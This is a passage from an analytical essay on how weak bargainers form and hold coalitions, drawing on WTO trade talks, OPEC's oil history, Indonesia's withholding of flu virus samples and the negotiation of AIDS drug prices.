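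In this model, large groups can hold together only when they gain little. If joining costs 149 and each member's effort gives every country 1, then 150 countries will join, and each will pay 149 to get 150. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found that when many countries are involved, such agreements achieve little more than having no agreement. The model treats all countries as identical, so it is too pessimistic about cases where a few countries care enough to pay others to join.

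One remedy is to withhold something from outsiders. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and nearly every country joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such sanction. The comparison is imperfect because Barrett estimates that the ozone ban was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted one even if no other country adopted it. The sanctions mattered mainly for stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries needed to be offered something in return for joining.

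Another common device is a clause that brings an agreement into force only when enough countries have ratified it. In the example above, a clause requiring all ten to ratify would give each country a choice between 15 and nothing. But if nine had signed, they could get 13 each by dropping the clause and going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth might not expect them to enforce it. Most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, and Barrett infers that the clauses mainly help countries to coordinate.

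Barrett's model does not cover trade talks, because governments can shut others out of a trade deal's benefits. In trade talks, groups of weak bargainers have mostly had to worry about side deals.

### The Like-Minded Group at Doha

The World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments negotiate trade rules, decides by consensus, but the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada long dominated the small meetings where members worked out that consensus. The Like-Minded Group began in 1996 and had 14 members by the WTO's November 2001 conference in Doha, Qatar. India led the group, which included Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya and Cuba. Its members wanted changes to the existing trade agreements, which they thought were unfair to them, and they opposed new negotiations on investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures.

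In *The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition*, Odell (2006) and the political scientist Amrita Narlikar reconstruct what the group did. It made detailed proposals, all of which would have moved value from rich countries to poor ones, and refused to concede anything until the rich countries had granted its demands. This strategy is called strictly distributive because it only tries to claim value from the other side. The group broke up in the last stage of the conference. Odell judges that it suffered a major loss and made small gains, especially on its leading issue, though it helped to delay another serious loss. It won less than the coalition on patents and public health, which combined its demands with some flexibility.

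Narlikar and Tussie (2003), in *Bargaining Together in Cancun*, explain why this strategy invites side deals. When a group asks for a lot and offers nothing, the other side can give up less by satisfying a few members separately, as in the £30 million case above. The group also couldn't easily soften its position, because it had built its agenda by adding up its members' concerns, and dropping any item would have let someone down. India's leadership may have made things worse, since smaller members could settle privately and still expect India to keep fighting. Once one member leaves, others fear being left alone and leave too.

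The members' other interests probably gave the rich countries leverage. Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe also belonged to a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states. At Doha, that group won an extension of the waiver that allowed the EU to give them trade preferences. The waiver was valuable to them but didn't benefit India.

Under a consensus rule any one member can block a decision, so on paper the rich countries would have had to win over all 14 members to break the group. But few governments want to be the only one blocking a deal that everyone else has accepted. More members must therefore hold firm in practice than the rules require, and a negotiator should plan for the higher number. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007), a law article, argues more generally that the WTO's legal structure helps coalitions last in some cases and hinders them in others.

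Odell and Narlikar offer their conclusion as a hypothesis for others to test, and one case can't establish it. The comparison with the health coalition is also imperfect because the two groups wanted different things. Whether a coalition counts as successful depends on the benchmark too. In *Introduction*, the book's opening chapter, Odell measures gains mainly against the position before the talks, which gives no credit to a group that only stops things from getting worse.

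### A group that held together and won nothing

Two years later, at the WTO's conference in Cancún, the G22 used the same strictly distributive strategy on farm trade and stayed united. Its members had less in common than the Like-Minded Group's did. Brazil and Argentina wanted to export more food, while India wanted to protect about 650 million people who depended on small farms. Midway through the conference, officials from rich countries were still predicting that the G22 would collapse. The United States reportedly offered some Central American members tariff quotas and threatened to slow regional integration.

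Narlikar and Tussie credit the group's survival largely to Brazil, China and India, which never gave the smaller members reason to think the core was splitting. The members had also settled their main quarrel before the conference by proposing a mixed formula for tariff cuts that both exporters and importers could accept. They backed their proposals with research and took care not to clash with other coalitions of poor countries.

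The conference ended without an agreement, so the G22 won none of its demands. The immediate cause was a dispute over investment and the other new topics, but Narlikar and Tussie think the farm talks would probably have failed anyway. They conclude that a group that keeps to a strictly distributive strategy to the end gets either very large gains or no deal. A weak bargainer with a poor fallback can be worse off with no deal than with a modest one.

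According to Ismail's summary in *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO Doha Round* (2011), Narlikar later advised coalitions to set an agenda that covers every member's concerns, have larger members compensate smaller ones, for example with better access to their markets, and show a willingness to negotiate. Ismail argues that a later coalition on industrial tariffs, the NAMA-11, did these things and stayed influential. But he headed the delegation of South Africa, which coordinated the NAMA-11, so he is not a neutral judge. He also concedes that the group still had lessons to learn about preventing defections after the talks collapsed in July 2008.

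### Whom to invite, and who decides

The best guide to whether a government will stay in a coalition is probably how much it cares about the central demand. In the 1980s, ten developing countries tried to keep services out of the trade talks and would not consult other developing countries about their draft. A rival alliance of 20 developing and nine developed countries, nicknamed Café au Lait because Colombia and Switzerland led it, concentrated on services and shared its research. Its draft became the basis for the declaration that launched the next round of talks. Many governments then copied the single-issue model, but most of the resulting alliances were short-lived because members moved to other groups when a topic they cared about more came up.

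A small, committed group can agree on a position quickly but can't lose many members. A large, loose group can survive some defections, but it tends to collect demands until it can't drop any of them. The example of the G22 suggests a compromise, in which a few committed members could carry out the threat by themselves and a wider group adds pressure. The committed members should be those who would lose most by giving up.

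Voting rules affect who is tempted to leave. If each member has one vote, nine small buyers can commit a large one that does most of the purchasing, and the large buyer may leave because it has the best prospects alone. If votes are proportional to purchases, small members have little say and little reason to refuse a side deal, and the supplier can win a vote by persuading one or two large buyers. Requiring a majority of members who also account for most of the purchases protects both large and small members, but it is slow, so it suits the final decision on a deal better than day-to-day bargaining.

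A coalition also has to choose who speaks for it. Patel (2007), in *New Faces in the Green Room*, found that some WTO coalitions kept one coordinator, as the G22's successor did with Brazil, while others, such as the African Group, rotated the job among able and willing members. A permanent coordinator builds up expertise, but the other members then depend on one government to report the other side's offers honestly. Sending two members to every meeting with the supplier is an easy safeguard against misreporting.

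### Making it expensive to leave

Members can raise the price of a side deal by paying deposits. Suppose each of the ten governments puts £4.5 million into a joint account and gets it back at the end of the talks unless it has settled alone. A side deal must then cover both the lost £3 million and the lost deposit, so buying off four members costs just over £30 million, and the supplier no longer gains by breaking up the group even in the expensive case. Deposits also limit the damage from members' fear that the coalition will fail. A member who is sure it will fail still wants its £4.5 million back, so the four can't cost less than £18 million.

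The deposit works only if the members would keep a leaver's money. To meet Barrett's condition, the coalition could divide the money among those who stay, so that they gain by enforcing the rule, and have an outside body such as a development bank hold the account. Penalties that a member must pay after leaving are weaker. Firms can enforce a lawful contract with one another in court, but a government that has left may refuse to pay. The poorest governments may be unable to afford deposits. Richer members could pay for them, which would also be a form of the compensation that Narlikar recommends.

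If the supplier has agreed to a clause that extends any member's better deal to all the others, four side deals in a group of ten turn into ten, and the supplier no longer saves money by dividing the group. The supplier will rarely sign such a clause before there is a contract, so until then the members have to promise one another to disclose and share whatever they are offered. Each member then keeps only a tenth of any payment, but favours on unrelated matters, such as a trade concession, are much harder to share. After the contract is signed, the clause also gives the supplier a reason to refuse any later discount, because it would have to give each one to all ten members.

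### Early signs of a split

- **The members can't agree on the least they would accept.** Delegates told Narlikar and Tussie that even one common position was hard enough to reach, let alone a joint fallback. Without a shared minimum, members can't tell a sensible concession from a defection.
- **An important member declines to sign a joint text.** In May 2019, 17 countries agreed in New Delhi to work as a like-minded group at the WTO, but Brazil, which had created the earlier coalition on farm trade, was one of five that refused, according to Third World Economics.
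- **Smaller members leave the work to the leader.** They send junior staff, stop contributing research and miss payments. They may already be expecting to benefit without taking part.
- **A member opens talks with the supplier or its home government about something else.** The offers at Cancún concerned tariff quotas and regional integration, not the farm rules that the G22 was fighting over.
- **A member can't discuss an offer because it has promised confidentiality.** Other members should assume that the offer is good, and ask the supplier to put it to everyone.
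- **Members start asking who else might leave.** By then the price of a side deal is already falling. The largest members have to recommit publicly, and quickly, because the others will take their cue from them.

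## Withholding what the supplier needs: oil and virus samples

A united coalition still needs something to bargain with, and the most direct option is to withhold an input the supplier needs. Oil exporters did this to Western oil companies in the early 1970s, and Indonesia did it in 2007 with samples of a deadly flu virus. The exporters ended up with many times their old income, and Indonesia's protest led to an international agreement on sharing vaccines. In both cases, though, it takes some work to separate the effects of withholding from what would have happened anyway.

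### Oil before OPEC

In 1960, seven Western companies (five American, plus BP and Shell) ran most of the international oil trade, from the wells to the filling stations. Host governments had granted them concessions, long contracts that gave the companies control of the oil in return for a share of the profits, usually half. Saudi Arabia's concession of 1933 ran for sixty years and covered an area the size of Texas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and New Mexico combined, according to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a chapter of a US Senate report. The companies also avoided competing, and those that shared Iraq's oil had agreed in 1928 not to do so anywhere in the former Ottoman Empire.

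Host states could tax the oil but had little other control over it. Iran tried to gain more control in 1951 by nationalising its oil industry. The big companies shut Iranian oil out of their markets and pumped more in neighbouring countries, which let them replace Iran's supply within months. In 1953 a coup backed by the United States and Britain removed the Iranian government.

The state's income was calculated from the posted price, a list price set by the companies, and not from the price the oil sold for. *Public Interest, Private Profits* (Petrini 2014) gives figures for the Persian Gulf in 1970. On a posted price of $1.80 a barrel, the state first took a royalty of an eighth, or 22.5 cents. Subtracting the royalty and about 24 cents for costs and allowances left a notional profit of $1.33. The state took half of that in tax, which brought its total to 89 cents.

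### OPEC's quiet first decade

Oil was plentiful in the late 1950s and its market price was falling. The oil companies cut the posted price of Arabian Light, the main Saudi crude, from $2.08 to $1.90 in early 1959, and to about $1.80 in August 1960, without the host governments' consent. A month later Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela met in Baghdad and founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). According to *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan 2014), their model was the Texas Railroad Commission, which rationed oil output in Texas. But OPEC's members could not ration output, because the companies still decided how much to pump.

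OPEC won no rise in the posted price in the 1960s, but the companies never cut it again, although the market price of Gulf oil fell from about $1.63 in 1960 to $1.25 in 1970. If the posted price had fallen by the same 38 cents, a Gulf state would have lost about 21 cents a barrel, nearly a quarter of its income. According to Shell figures cited by Petrini, governments in the Eastern Hemisphere took 86 cents a barrel in 1970, up from 71 cents in 1960, while the big companies' earnings fell from 57 cents to 33. Resources, a magazine that covered these events as they happened, credited OPEC with the freeze. The companies might have hesitated to cut the price again even without OPEC, so OPEC probably won Gulf states at most 21 cents a barrel.

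### Libya picks on the weakest company

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in September 1969. The previous government had given many of its concessions to independents, companies outside the seven major oil companies. A former Libyan oil minister quoted by the journalist Sampson said the country preferred independents because they had few interests elsewhere in the Eastern Hemisphere and would look for oil quickly. This also meant they had poor alternatives to Libyan oil. Independents pumped about half of Libya's oil according to Sampson, or nearly 70% according to Petrini.

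In early 1970 Libya demanded a higher posted price. When the companies refused, it ordered them to cut production. Occidental, an American independent, suffered most because it had no other crude for its European refineries. In July its chief executive, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon to sell it replacement oil at cost. Exxon offered oil only at the normal price for outsiders, and Occidental accepted Libya's terms on 4 September.

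As with the buyers in the previous section, the large companies' side was only as strong as its most desperate member. Occidental might not have settled if Exxon had sold it cheap crude, but Exxon had little reason to rescue a competitor.

BP and Shell still wanted to hold out, because other governments would demand whatever Libya got. The US State Department objected because it feared that Libya would cut off Europe and that European governments would then buy directly from Libya. A White House adviser, Peter Flanigan, also noted that higher prices would fall almost entirely on Europe and Japan, which would give American industry an advantage. The US government therefore had its own reasons to let the companies lose. By mid-October every big company in Libya had signed. Shell signed last, after Libya had shut down all of Shell's production there. The posted price of Libyan oil rose by 30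 cents to about $2.53, and the tax rate went from 50% to between 54% and 58%, depending on the company.

### The companies form a coalition of their own

By the end of 1970 the Gulf states had a 55% tax rate too, and Venezuela had set its own at 60%. In January 1971 Libya demanded more, arguing that its earlier gain no longer put it ahead. The companies called this leapfrogging and saw no end to it.

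The big companies and sixteen independents responded by jointly proposing one five-year settlement with all of OPEC, and eleven more companies later backed the proposal. Fifteen companies also agreed to share the losses if Libya shut down any one of them. Hammer had asked Exxon for roughly the same help six months earlier. The US Justice Department waived its antitrust objections.

Here the dominant oil companies wanted a single negotiation, but the weaker oil-producing states refused. Iran and Saudi Arabia told an American envoy that the Gulf states would guarantee five years of stability, whatever Libya did, if the companies dealt with them separately. That appealed to the big companies, which got most of their oil from the Gulf. The independents suspected that separate talks would leave them worse off in Libya. The companies then split their negotiating team in two.

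The six Gulf states set a deadline and threatened to stop exports. They asked for an extra 54 cents on the posted price, and the companies offered 15. The Tehran agreement of 14 February 1971 gave them a basic rise of 35 cents, a 55% tax rate and further annual increases. Counting the other adjustments, Petrini puts the gain for one Iranian crude at almost 49 cents.

Libya then used the threat of a wider stoppage to get more. Algeria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia joined it in threatening to cut off production a week after the Tehran agreement, according to *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974), a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO. Iraq and Saudi Arabia had signed the Tehran agreement, which was supposed to rule this out. The Tripoli agreement of 2 April raised Libya's posted price by about 90 cents, to roughly $3.45.

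The companies lost less than these figures suggest, because they could charge their customers more. Prices of refined products in Europe rose by between 50% and 100% after the two agreements, and Petrini concludes that the big companies largely succeeded in protecting their profits. When Occidental gave in to Libya, it had said that its contracts let it pass on higher costs. The consumers who paid took no part in either set of talks. A coalition that asks for something its supplier can't pass on to customers is likely to face more resistance than OPEC did.

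### From bargaining to decree

| Date | What changed | Posted price, Arabian Light | Gulf tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1959 | Before the companies' cuts | $2.08 | 50% |
| Autumn 1960 | After two cuts | $1.80 | 50% |
| End of 1970 | Gulf states match Libya's tax gain | $1.80 | 55% |
| February 1971 | Tehran agreement | $2.18 | 55% |
| January 1972 | Geneva agreement, after the dollar's devaluation | $2.48 | 55% |
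| Mid-1973 | Scheduled rises and another dollar adjustment | $2.90 | 55% |
| 16 October 1973 | Gulf states raise the price themselves | $5.12 | 55% |
| January 1974 | Gulf states raise it again | $11.65 | 55% |

The five-year Tehran agreement lasted 32 months. In October 1973 the six Gulf states broke off new talks with the companies and announced their own price. One company told GAO that this raised its payments to governments from about $1.75 to $3.00 a barrel. At the January 1974 price, a Gulf state collected about $7 a barrel, nearly eight times what it got in 1970.

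The October rise coincided with a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and some other countries that supported Israel. OPEC took no part in this embargo, and Colgan estimates that for a few months the cuts removed only about 4% of OPEC's output, or 2% to 4% of the world's. But a small shortfall can raise the price a lot when buyers can't adjust quickly. Suppose a 10% price rise makes drivers and factories use only 0.5% less oil at first. If supply falls by 3%, the price would have to rise by about 60% to cut consumption to match.

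The exporters also took over the concessions. Under an agreement of December 1972, four Gulf states were to buy a 25% share, rising to 51% by 1983, and could pay for it from their oil earnings. The exporters moved faster than this timetable too. According to Colgan, Kuwait took over its industry between 1975 and 1977, and Saudi Arabia did so in stages between 1973 and 1980.

### How much of this did the coalition win?

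One rival explanation is that the market had shifted in the producers' favour. The Suez Canal had been closed since 1967, Syria had blocked a major pipeline from Saudi Arabia in 1970, and Libya's oil was close to Europe and low in sulphur when Europeans were starting to worry about air pollution. Resources attributed the 1971 gains to shrewd bargaining "under a unique set of circumstances". The loss of American spare capacity mattered even more. An Arab embargo in 1967 had failed because the United States and others pumped more, but by 1972 Texas had stopped limiting its wells' output.

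In 1971 the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon offered another explanation, that the deal between a foreign company and its host is an "obsolescing bargain". Before a company drills, it can take its money elsewhere, so the state has to offer generous terms. Once the company has spent the money, it will stay as long as the price covers its running costs, so the state can ask for more. Gulf oil fits this well, because in 1960 it cost about 18 cents a barrel to produce and sold for $1.63. A company would rather have given up most of the difference than leave. By 1970 governments were already taking nearly 70% of the profits in the Gulf.

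The four founders of the copper exporters' council (Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia) also took control of foreign-owned mines in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But they never managed to raise the price of copper for long, and it fell sharply after 1974. Taking over a mine or an oilfield therefore doesn't seem to require a strong cartel, so Vernon's argument probably explains most of the change in ownership.

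A tight market accounts for the timing and for a good part of the price rise in 1973. It explains much less well why the price stayed near its new level in 1975, when a recession had cut demand and OPEC's members had plenty of idle wells. Saudi Arabia produced over a million barrels a day less that year than in 1974. This looks like deliberate restraint, though it could have been the choice of one large exporter with more income than it could easily spend.

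The coalition helped most clearly by keeping other exporters from undercutting a member in a dispute. Iran's neighbours had supplied its customers in 1951, but Libya's neighbours helped it threaten a stoppage in 1971. OPEC also spread each gain quickly. After one weak company gave in to Libya, tax rates rose across the Gulf within months. Libya had won that first concession without a coalition, however.

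### Colgan's test of the quotas

OPEC first set production quotas for its members in 1982. Colgan tested whether membership had restrained countries' output since then, and found little sign that it had. Countries that joined increased their output about as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before. From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas in 96% of months, and its nine main members produced 10% more than they had agreed to, an excess of about 1.8 million barrels a day. Changes in quotas accounted for less than 2% of the month-to-month variation in output.

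Colgan also compared the share of proven reserves that each of 42 producers pumps per year. OPEC members' rates were about 4 percentage points lower than those of other producers. The gap shrank to 0.7 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once he allowed for reserves per person, the risk to investors, war and a few other factors. Countries with a lot of oil per person have less need to pump it quickly, and they are also likely to join OPEC. Colgan thinks the organisation is mainly a political club. He estimates that membership brings a country diplomatic representation from about nine more states.

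Levi, in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, thought Colgan's argument went too far, and the two continued the dispute in *Does OPEC Matter?*. One of Levi's objections was that a country that has decided to pump slowly has little reason to attract investors. If so, controlling for investment risk would hide part of OPEC's effect. Colgan replied that governments in Nigeria, Venezuela and Iraq had repeatedly said they wanted to produce more.

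Colgan and Levi also disagreed about the size of the gap. If we take Colgan's statistically insignificant estimate at face value, members other than Saudi Arabia held back 1.6 million barrels a day in 2009, or 2% of the world market. Colgan thinks this would raise prices by a few per cent at most in the long run. Levi answered that an average over three decades could hide much larger effects in particular years.

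The uncertainty in Colgan's estimate supports Levi's caution. His 0.7-point gap has a standard error of nearly one point, so the data are compatible with OPEC members pumping anywhere from 2.6 points slower to 1.2 points faster than they otherwise would. The economist James Smith, whose work Colgan cites, concluded that OPEC was "much more than a noncooperative oligopoly" but less than a smoothly working cartel. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sides with Colgan, partly because output in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates was rarely more or less volatile than in the United States between 1993 and 2022. That is weak evidence, since a cartel could keep output both steady and low.

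Colgan's quota tests cover a period when OPEC had weakened, and they can't show what it did in the 1970s, when members set prices instead of output. His data also stop before 2016, when OPEC joined Russia and others to form OPEC+, which agreed in 2020 to cut 9.7 million barrels a day as the pandemic reduced demand. But members' record of cheating on their quotas is hard to dispute. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia tried to hold up the price while other members overproduced and new fields opened outside OPEC. Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 4 million in 1985. The kingdom then gave up and pumped more, and the price fell by more than half in 1986.

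### OPEC in late 2026

OPEC lost Qatar in 2019, Ecuador in 2020 and, at the start of 2024, Angola, which objected to its quota. That left twelve members in 2025. The United Arab Emirates left in May 2026. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported on 29 November, in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, that Iraq has warned that it may also leave if its quota doesn't go up.

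OPEC+ had planned to base its 2027 quotas on a first review of how much each member can produce. The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq considers too low, and Kazakhstan disputes its figure too. The group kept its existing targets, which delegates said would apply until the end of March, and put off a decision until its next meeting in June 2027 or earlier. Its statement left out next year's quotas, which it normally lists. A coalition that divides a sacrifice according to capacity gives every member a reason to exaggerate its own, so members need to agree on how to measure capacity before they have a sacrifice to divide.

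The quotas matter little at the moment because most members are already pumping close to their limits, according to Business Standard's *Opec+ to keep oil production quotas unchanged in early 2027, say delegates* (2026). Prices are high because the war with Iran has slowed tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Brent crude has traded between $72 and $114 a barrel since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and stood at about $91 in late November, according to Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). Exporters with oil to sell benefit from the high prices whether or not they belong to OPEC.

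### Indonesia's flu samples

For decades, laboratories around the world had sent flu virus samples for free to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The network tracked how the viruses were changing and gave suitable strains to vaccine companies. Governments that supplied samples had no claim on the vaccines. This mattered little for ordinary flu, but much more for H5N1, a bird flu that was killing most people known to have caught it. By 16 February 2007, Indonesia had recorded 81 cases and 63 deaths, more deaths than any other country, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

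Indonesia's government learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians would have to buy at a commercial price if they could get it at all. The government stopped sending samples to WHO and opened talks with another vaccine company, Baxter. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) describes how Indonesia withheld samples for much of 2007 and treats the episode as a lesson in the limits of international law. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the viruses, and no rule clearly obliged it to hand them over.

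WHO's member states agreed in May 2007 to negotiate a new system. Three years later the talks had still not succeeded, and Irwin (2010) examined why in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*. Meanwhile, a different flu, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009. Rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, so WHO had to ask for donations. It obtained pledges of around 200 million doses and delivered 78 million to 77 countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

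The member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Indonesia's protest clearly started the negotiations, but its part in concluding them is less clear, because the 2009 pandemic had embarrassed the rich countries and shown everyone else what to expect from voluntary donations.

### What companies promised and what has arrived

Under the 2011 framework, a vaccine company that receives pandemic flu viruses from the network signs a contract with WHO and chooses from a list of commitments. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as the vaccine is produced, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year in total, which was half the network's running cost when the framework began.

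The money has arrived and pays for laboratories and preparation in poorer countries. More than a dozen companies have signed contracts, but nobody has received pandemic vaccine under them because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. Covid-19 didn't count because the framework covers only influenza.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend the idea to other diseases and to tests and treatments. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. If companies made a billion doses of a new vaccine in the first few months, WHO would get up to 200 million. The minimum donation of 100 million doses would cover fewer than one in thirty people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, though that is still more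 than those countries could count on in 2009.

None of it applies yet, because the agreement can't open for signature until members adopt an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The annex will set out how countries share samples and genetic data and what companies owe in return. Members missed their original deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. In November they reaffirmed that they would finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

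The main dispute, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, is over standard contracts that would bind anyone who gets access to a pathogen. More than 80 countries, including the African states, want these contracts and submitted drafts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that scientists and companies will avoid the system if obligations apply from the earliest stages of research. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported in October that members had also discussed leaving influenza out of the annex's definition of pandemic pathogens.

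### When withholding works

Samples gave Indonesia leverage partly because its lineage of H5N1 circulated almost nowhere else. In a pandemic, other countries soon have samples of their own, so a country that refuses to share has a monopoly for a few weeks at most. A coalition withholding samples would then need every affected country to join, including rich ones that have no reason to.

The input also has to be slow to replace. Libyan oil was slow to replace in 1970 because tankers were scarce and the route from the Gulf to Europe ran round Africa. Copper was easier to replace because users could turn to scrap or aluminium. Whether a coalition can usefully withhold inputs such as chips or electricity from AI labs will also depend on how quickly the labs can replace them.

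Finally, withholding has to hurt the coalition less than it hurts the supplier. Oil is unusually well suited to this, because a state that leaves it in the ground can sell it later. A government that cuts output by a fifth also breaks even once its income per barrel rises by a quarter. Gaddafi told the companies that Libyans had lived without oil for 5,000 years and could do so again for a few more. Indonesia was in a worse position, because withholding its virus samples made it harder for anyone to develop a vaccine that matched the strain killing Indonesians. It also put other countries at risk, which made the threat alarming but difficult to keep up.

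Withholding a resource gives the other side a reason to find substitutes. After 1973 the main oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and built up emergency stocks, and high prices made drilling profitable in places like Alaska and the North Sea. The United States is now the world's largest oil producer. Colgan noted in 2014 that exporters had not tried an international embargo since 1973, after trying three in the previous two decades.

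Vaccine makers can use a virus's genetic sequence as a substitute for a physical sample. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a sample. Governments negotiating the annex therefore want it to cover sequence data as well, but copying data is much easier than shipping a vial.

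Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that linking access to pathogens with a share of vaccines doesn't give countries reliable leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere and it may be impossible to prove which source they used. He thinks governments should instead set conditions when a company applies to sell its product, because their leverage is reliable at that point. This would work best for countries with large markets. A small, poor country that refuses to approve a vaccine in a pandemic mostly hurts its own people, unless it can get the same product from someone else.

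## Finding another source of supply: patented medicines

A buyer who can get the same product elsewhere doesn't need to withhold anything from the supplier. In the early 2000s, poor and middle-income countries bargained this way with the companies that held the patents on AIDS drugs. Chemists in India and Brazil already knew how to make the pills, but the governments still needed a secure legal right to buy the copies and some assurance that the United States would not punish them for it. The coalition that formed in 2001 helped with both. The price of treatment fell enormously over the same few years, though the coalition was only partly responsible.

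### How a dozen companies obtained a treaty

Until the 1990s, governments could decide whether to grant patents on medicines. India stopped granting them in the early 1970s, which let its companies copy foreign drugs and sell them cheaply. Chile refused them too, until an American association of drug companies demanded a change. According to Sell's *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), the association rejected the Chilean government's first proposal in 1990 and declared itself satisfied only when Chile offered patents lasting fifteen years.

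The heads of twelve American companies, among them Pfizer, Merck and IBM, wanted strong patents everywhere. In 1988 their Intellectual Property Committee and its counterparts in Europe and Japan gave trade negotiators a proposal. These groups got most of what they wanted in the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) of 1994, which every member of the WTO must accept. Members must grant patents on almost every kind of invention, including medicines, for twenty years from the date of application.

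*Distributive Politics and International Institutions* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2004) argues that poorer countries agreed largely because the alternative looked worse. The United States could put tariffs, typically of 100%, on countries whose trade practices it considered unfair, and it opened more than ninety unfair-trade cases between 1985 and 1992. It could also credibly threaten to leave the world trade system and deal with each country separately.

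The companies' arguments also mattered. American courts had long treated patents as monopolies, but the committee persuaded officials to see weak patent protection abroad as a trade problem. Pfizer also led the campaign for new rules on foreign investment in the same talks, but the results were disappointing, so Sell doubts that money and power alone decided the outcome on patents.

Developing countries won some exceptions. IISD (2003), published by a sustainable development think tank, lists longer transition periods, parallel importing (importing a patented product from a country where its owner sells it for less) and compulsory licensing. Under a compulsory licence, a government lets someone make or import a patented product without the owner's consent. It must usually try to negotiate with the owner first, except in an emergency, and the owner is entitled to payment.

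### What a licence does to the price

Suppose a health ministry can afford at most $2,000 a year for each AIDS patient, and the patent holder's pills cost $100 a year to make. With no other supplier, an even split of the $1,900 gain puts the price at $1,050. Now suppose the government can license a local factory to make the same pills for $290, and would pay the patent holder a royalty of $10. The ministry then won't pay the patent holder more than $300. The company would earn $200 a patient by matching that price and only $10 by refusing, so it should cut its price, and the government never has to issue the licence.

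A health ministry's threat to find another supplier is weaker if the company's home government may retaliate. Suppose that government would impose tariffs that cost the ministry's country $20 million a year. That comes to $200 per patient if the ministry treats 100,000 people, but $2,000 if it treats 10,000.

| Ministry's position | Cost of using a licence, per patient per year | Price the company can charge |
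|---|---|---|
| No right to a licence, or nobody to make the pills | No licence possible | $1,050 |
| Licence without retaliation | $300 | $300 |
| Certain retaliation, 100,000 patients | $500 | $500 |
| Certain retaliation, 10,000 patients | $2,300 | $1,050 |
| One-in-four chance of retaliation, 10,000 patients | $800 | $800 |

A coalition can't do much about the factory's costs, but it can make retaliation less likely. In the example, cutting the chance of retaliation from 100% to 25% saves the smaller country $250 a patient.

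Benoliel and Salama (2010), in *Towards an Intellectual Property Bargaining Theory*, argue that inventing more can weaken a developing country's bargaining position because it exposes the country to more kinds of sanction. They therefore rank India and China below Brazil, Thailand and South Africa in bargaining power over drug patents.

The example also leaves out the company's other customers. A company may refuse one ministry a discount if it expects twenty others to ask for the same.

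### South Africa, Cipla and Brazil

In 1997 South Africa passed a law that allowed parallel imports of medicines and encouraged the use of generics, copies sold without the brand name. Thirty-nine drug companies sued to stop it, and the US government and later the EU claimed that the law broke TRIPS. In *Trade Diplomacy, the Rule of Law and the Problem of Asymmetric Risks* (2003), the lawyer Frederick Abbott says he thinks it plainly did not. When he asked WTO officials why they weren't saying so, they told him speaking for members was not their role.

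Campaigners were more effective. They embarrassed Al Gore, who was running for president, into softening his position, and in May 2000 the US government accepted the use of compulsory licences for AIDS drugs in sub-Saharan Africa. The companies dropped their case in April 2001 and paid the South African government's legal costs. Halabi (2014), in *Multipolarity, Intellectual Property, and the Internationalization of Public Health Law*, points out that South Africa guaranteed in return to respect TRIPS, though it gave up nothing by doing so if Abbott is right about the law.

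Two months earlier, the Indian company Cipla had offered a year's supply of a three-drug AIDS treatment to the medical charity Doctors Without Borders for $350 and to governments for $600. Comparable treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year in rich countries. The offer gave the public a rough idea of what the pills cost to make, and gave every government a price to quote to the patent holders.

In 1996 Brazil promised free treatment to everyone with AIDS. A state laboratory copied the older drugs, which were not patented in Brazil, and could have copied the newer ones under a compulsory licence. Merck cut the prices of two of its drugs by about 60% in March 2001. Roche held out until August, when the health minister announced a compulsory licence for its drug nelfinavir. Within days Roche cut its price by a further 40%, and the minister dropped the licence. The United States had challenged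 Brazil's patent law at the WTO, but it withdrew the complaint in June.

*Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* gives the average price of a year's treatment with one common combination of AIDS drugs in five countries:

| Country | May 2001 | May 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $1,416 | $1,307 |
| Mexico | $3,914 | $3,820 |
| Argentina | $5,182 | $1,339 |
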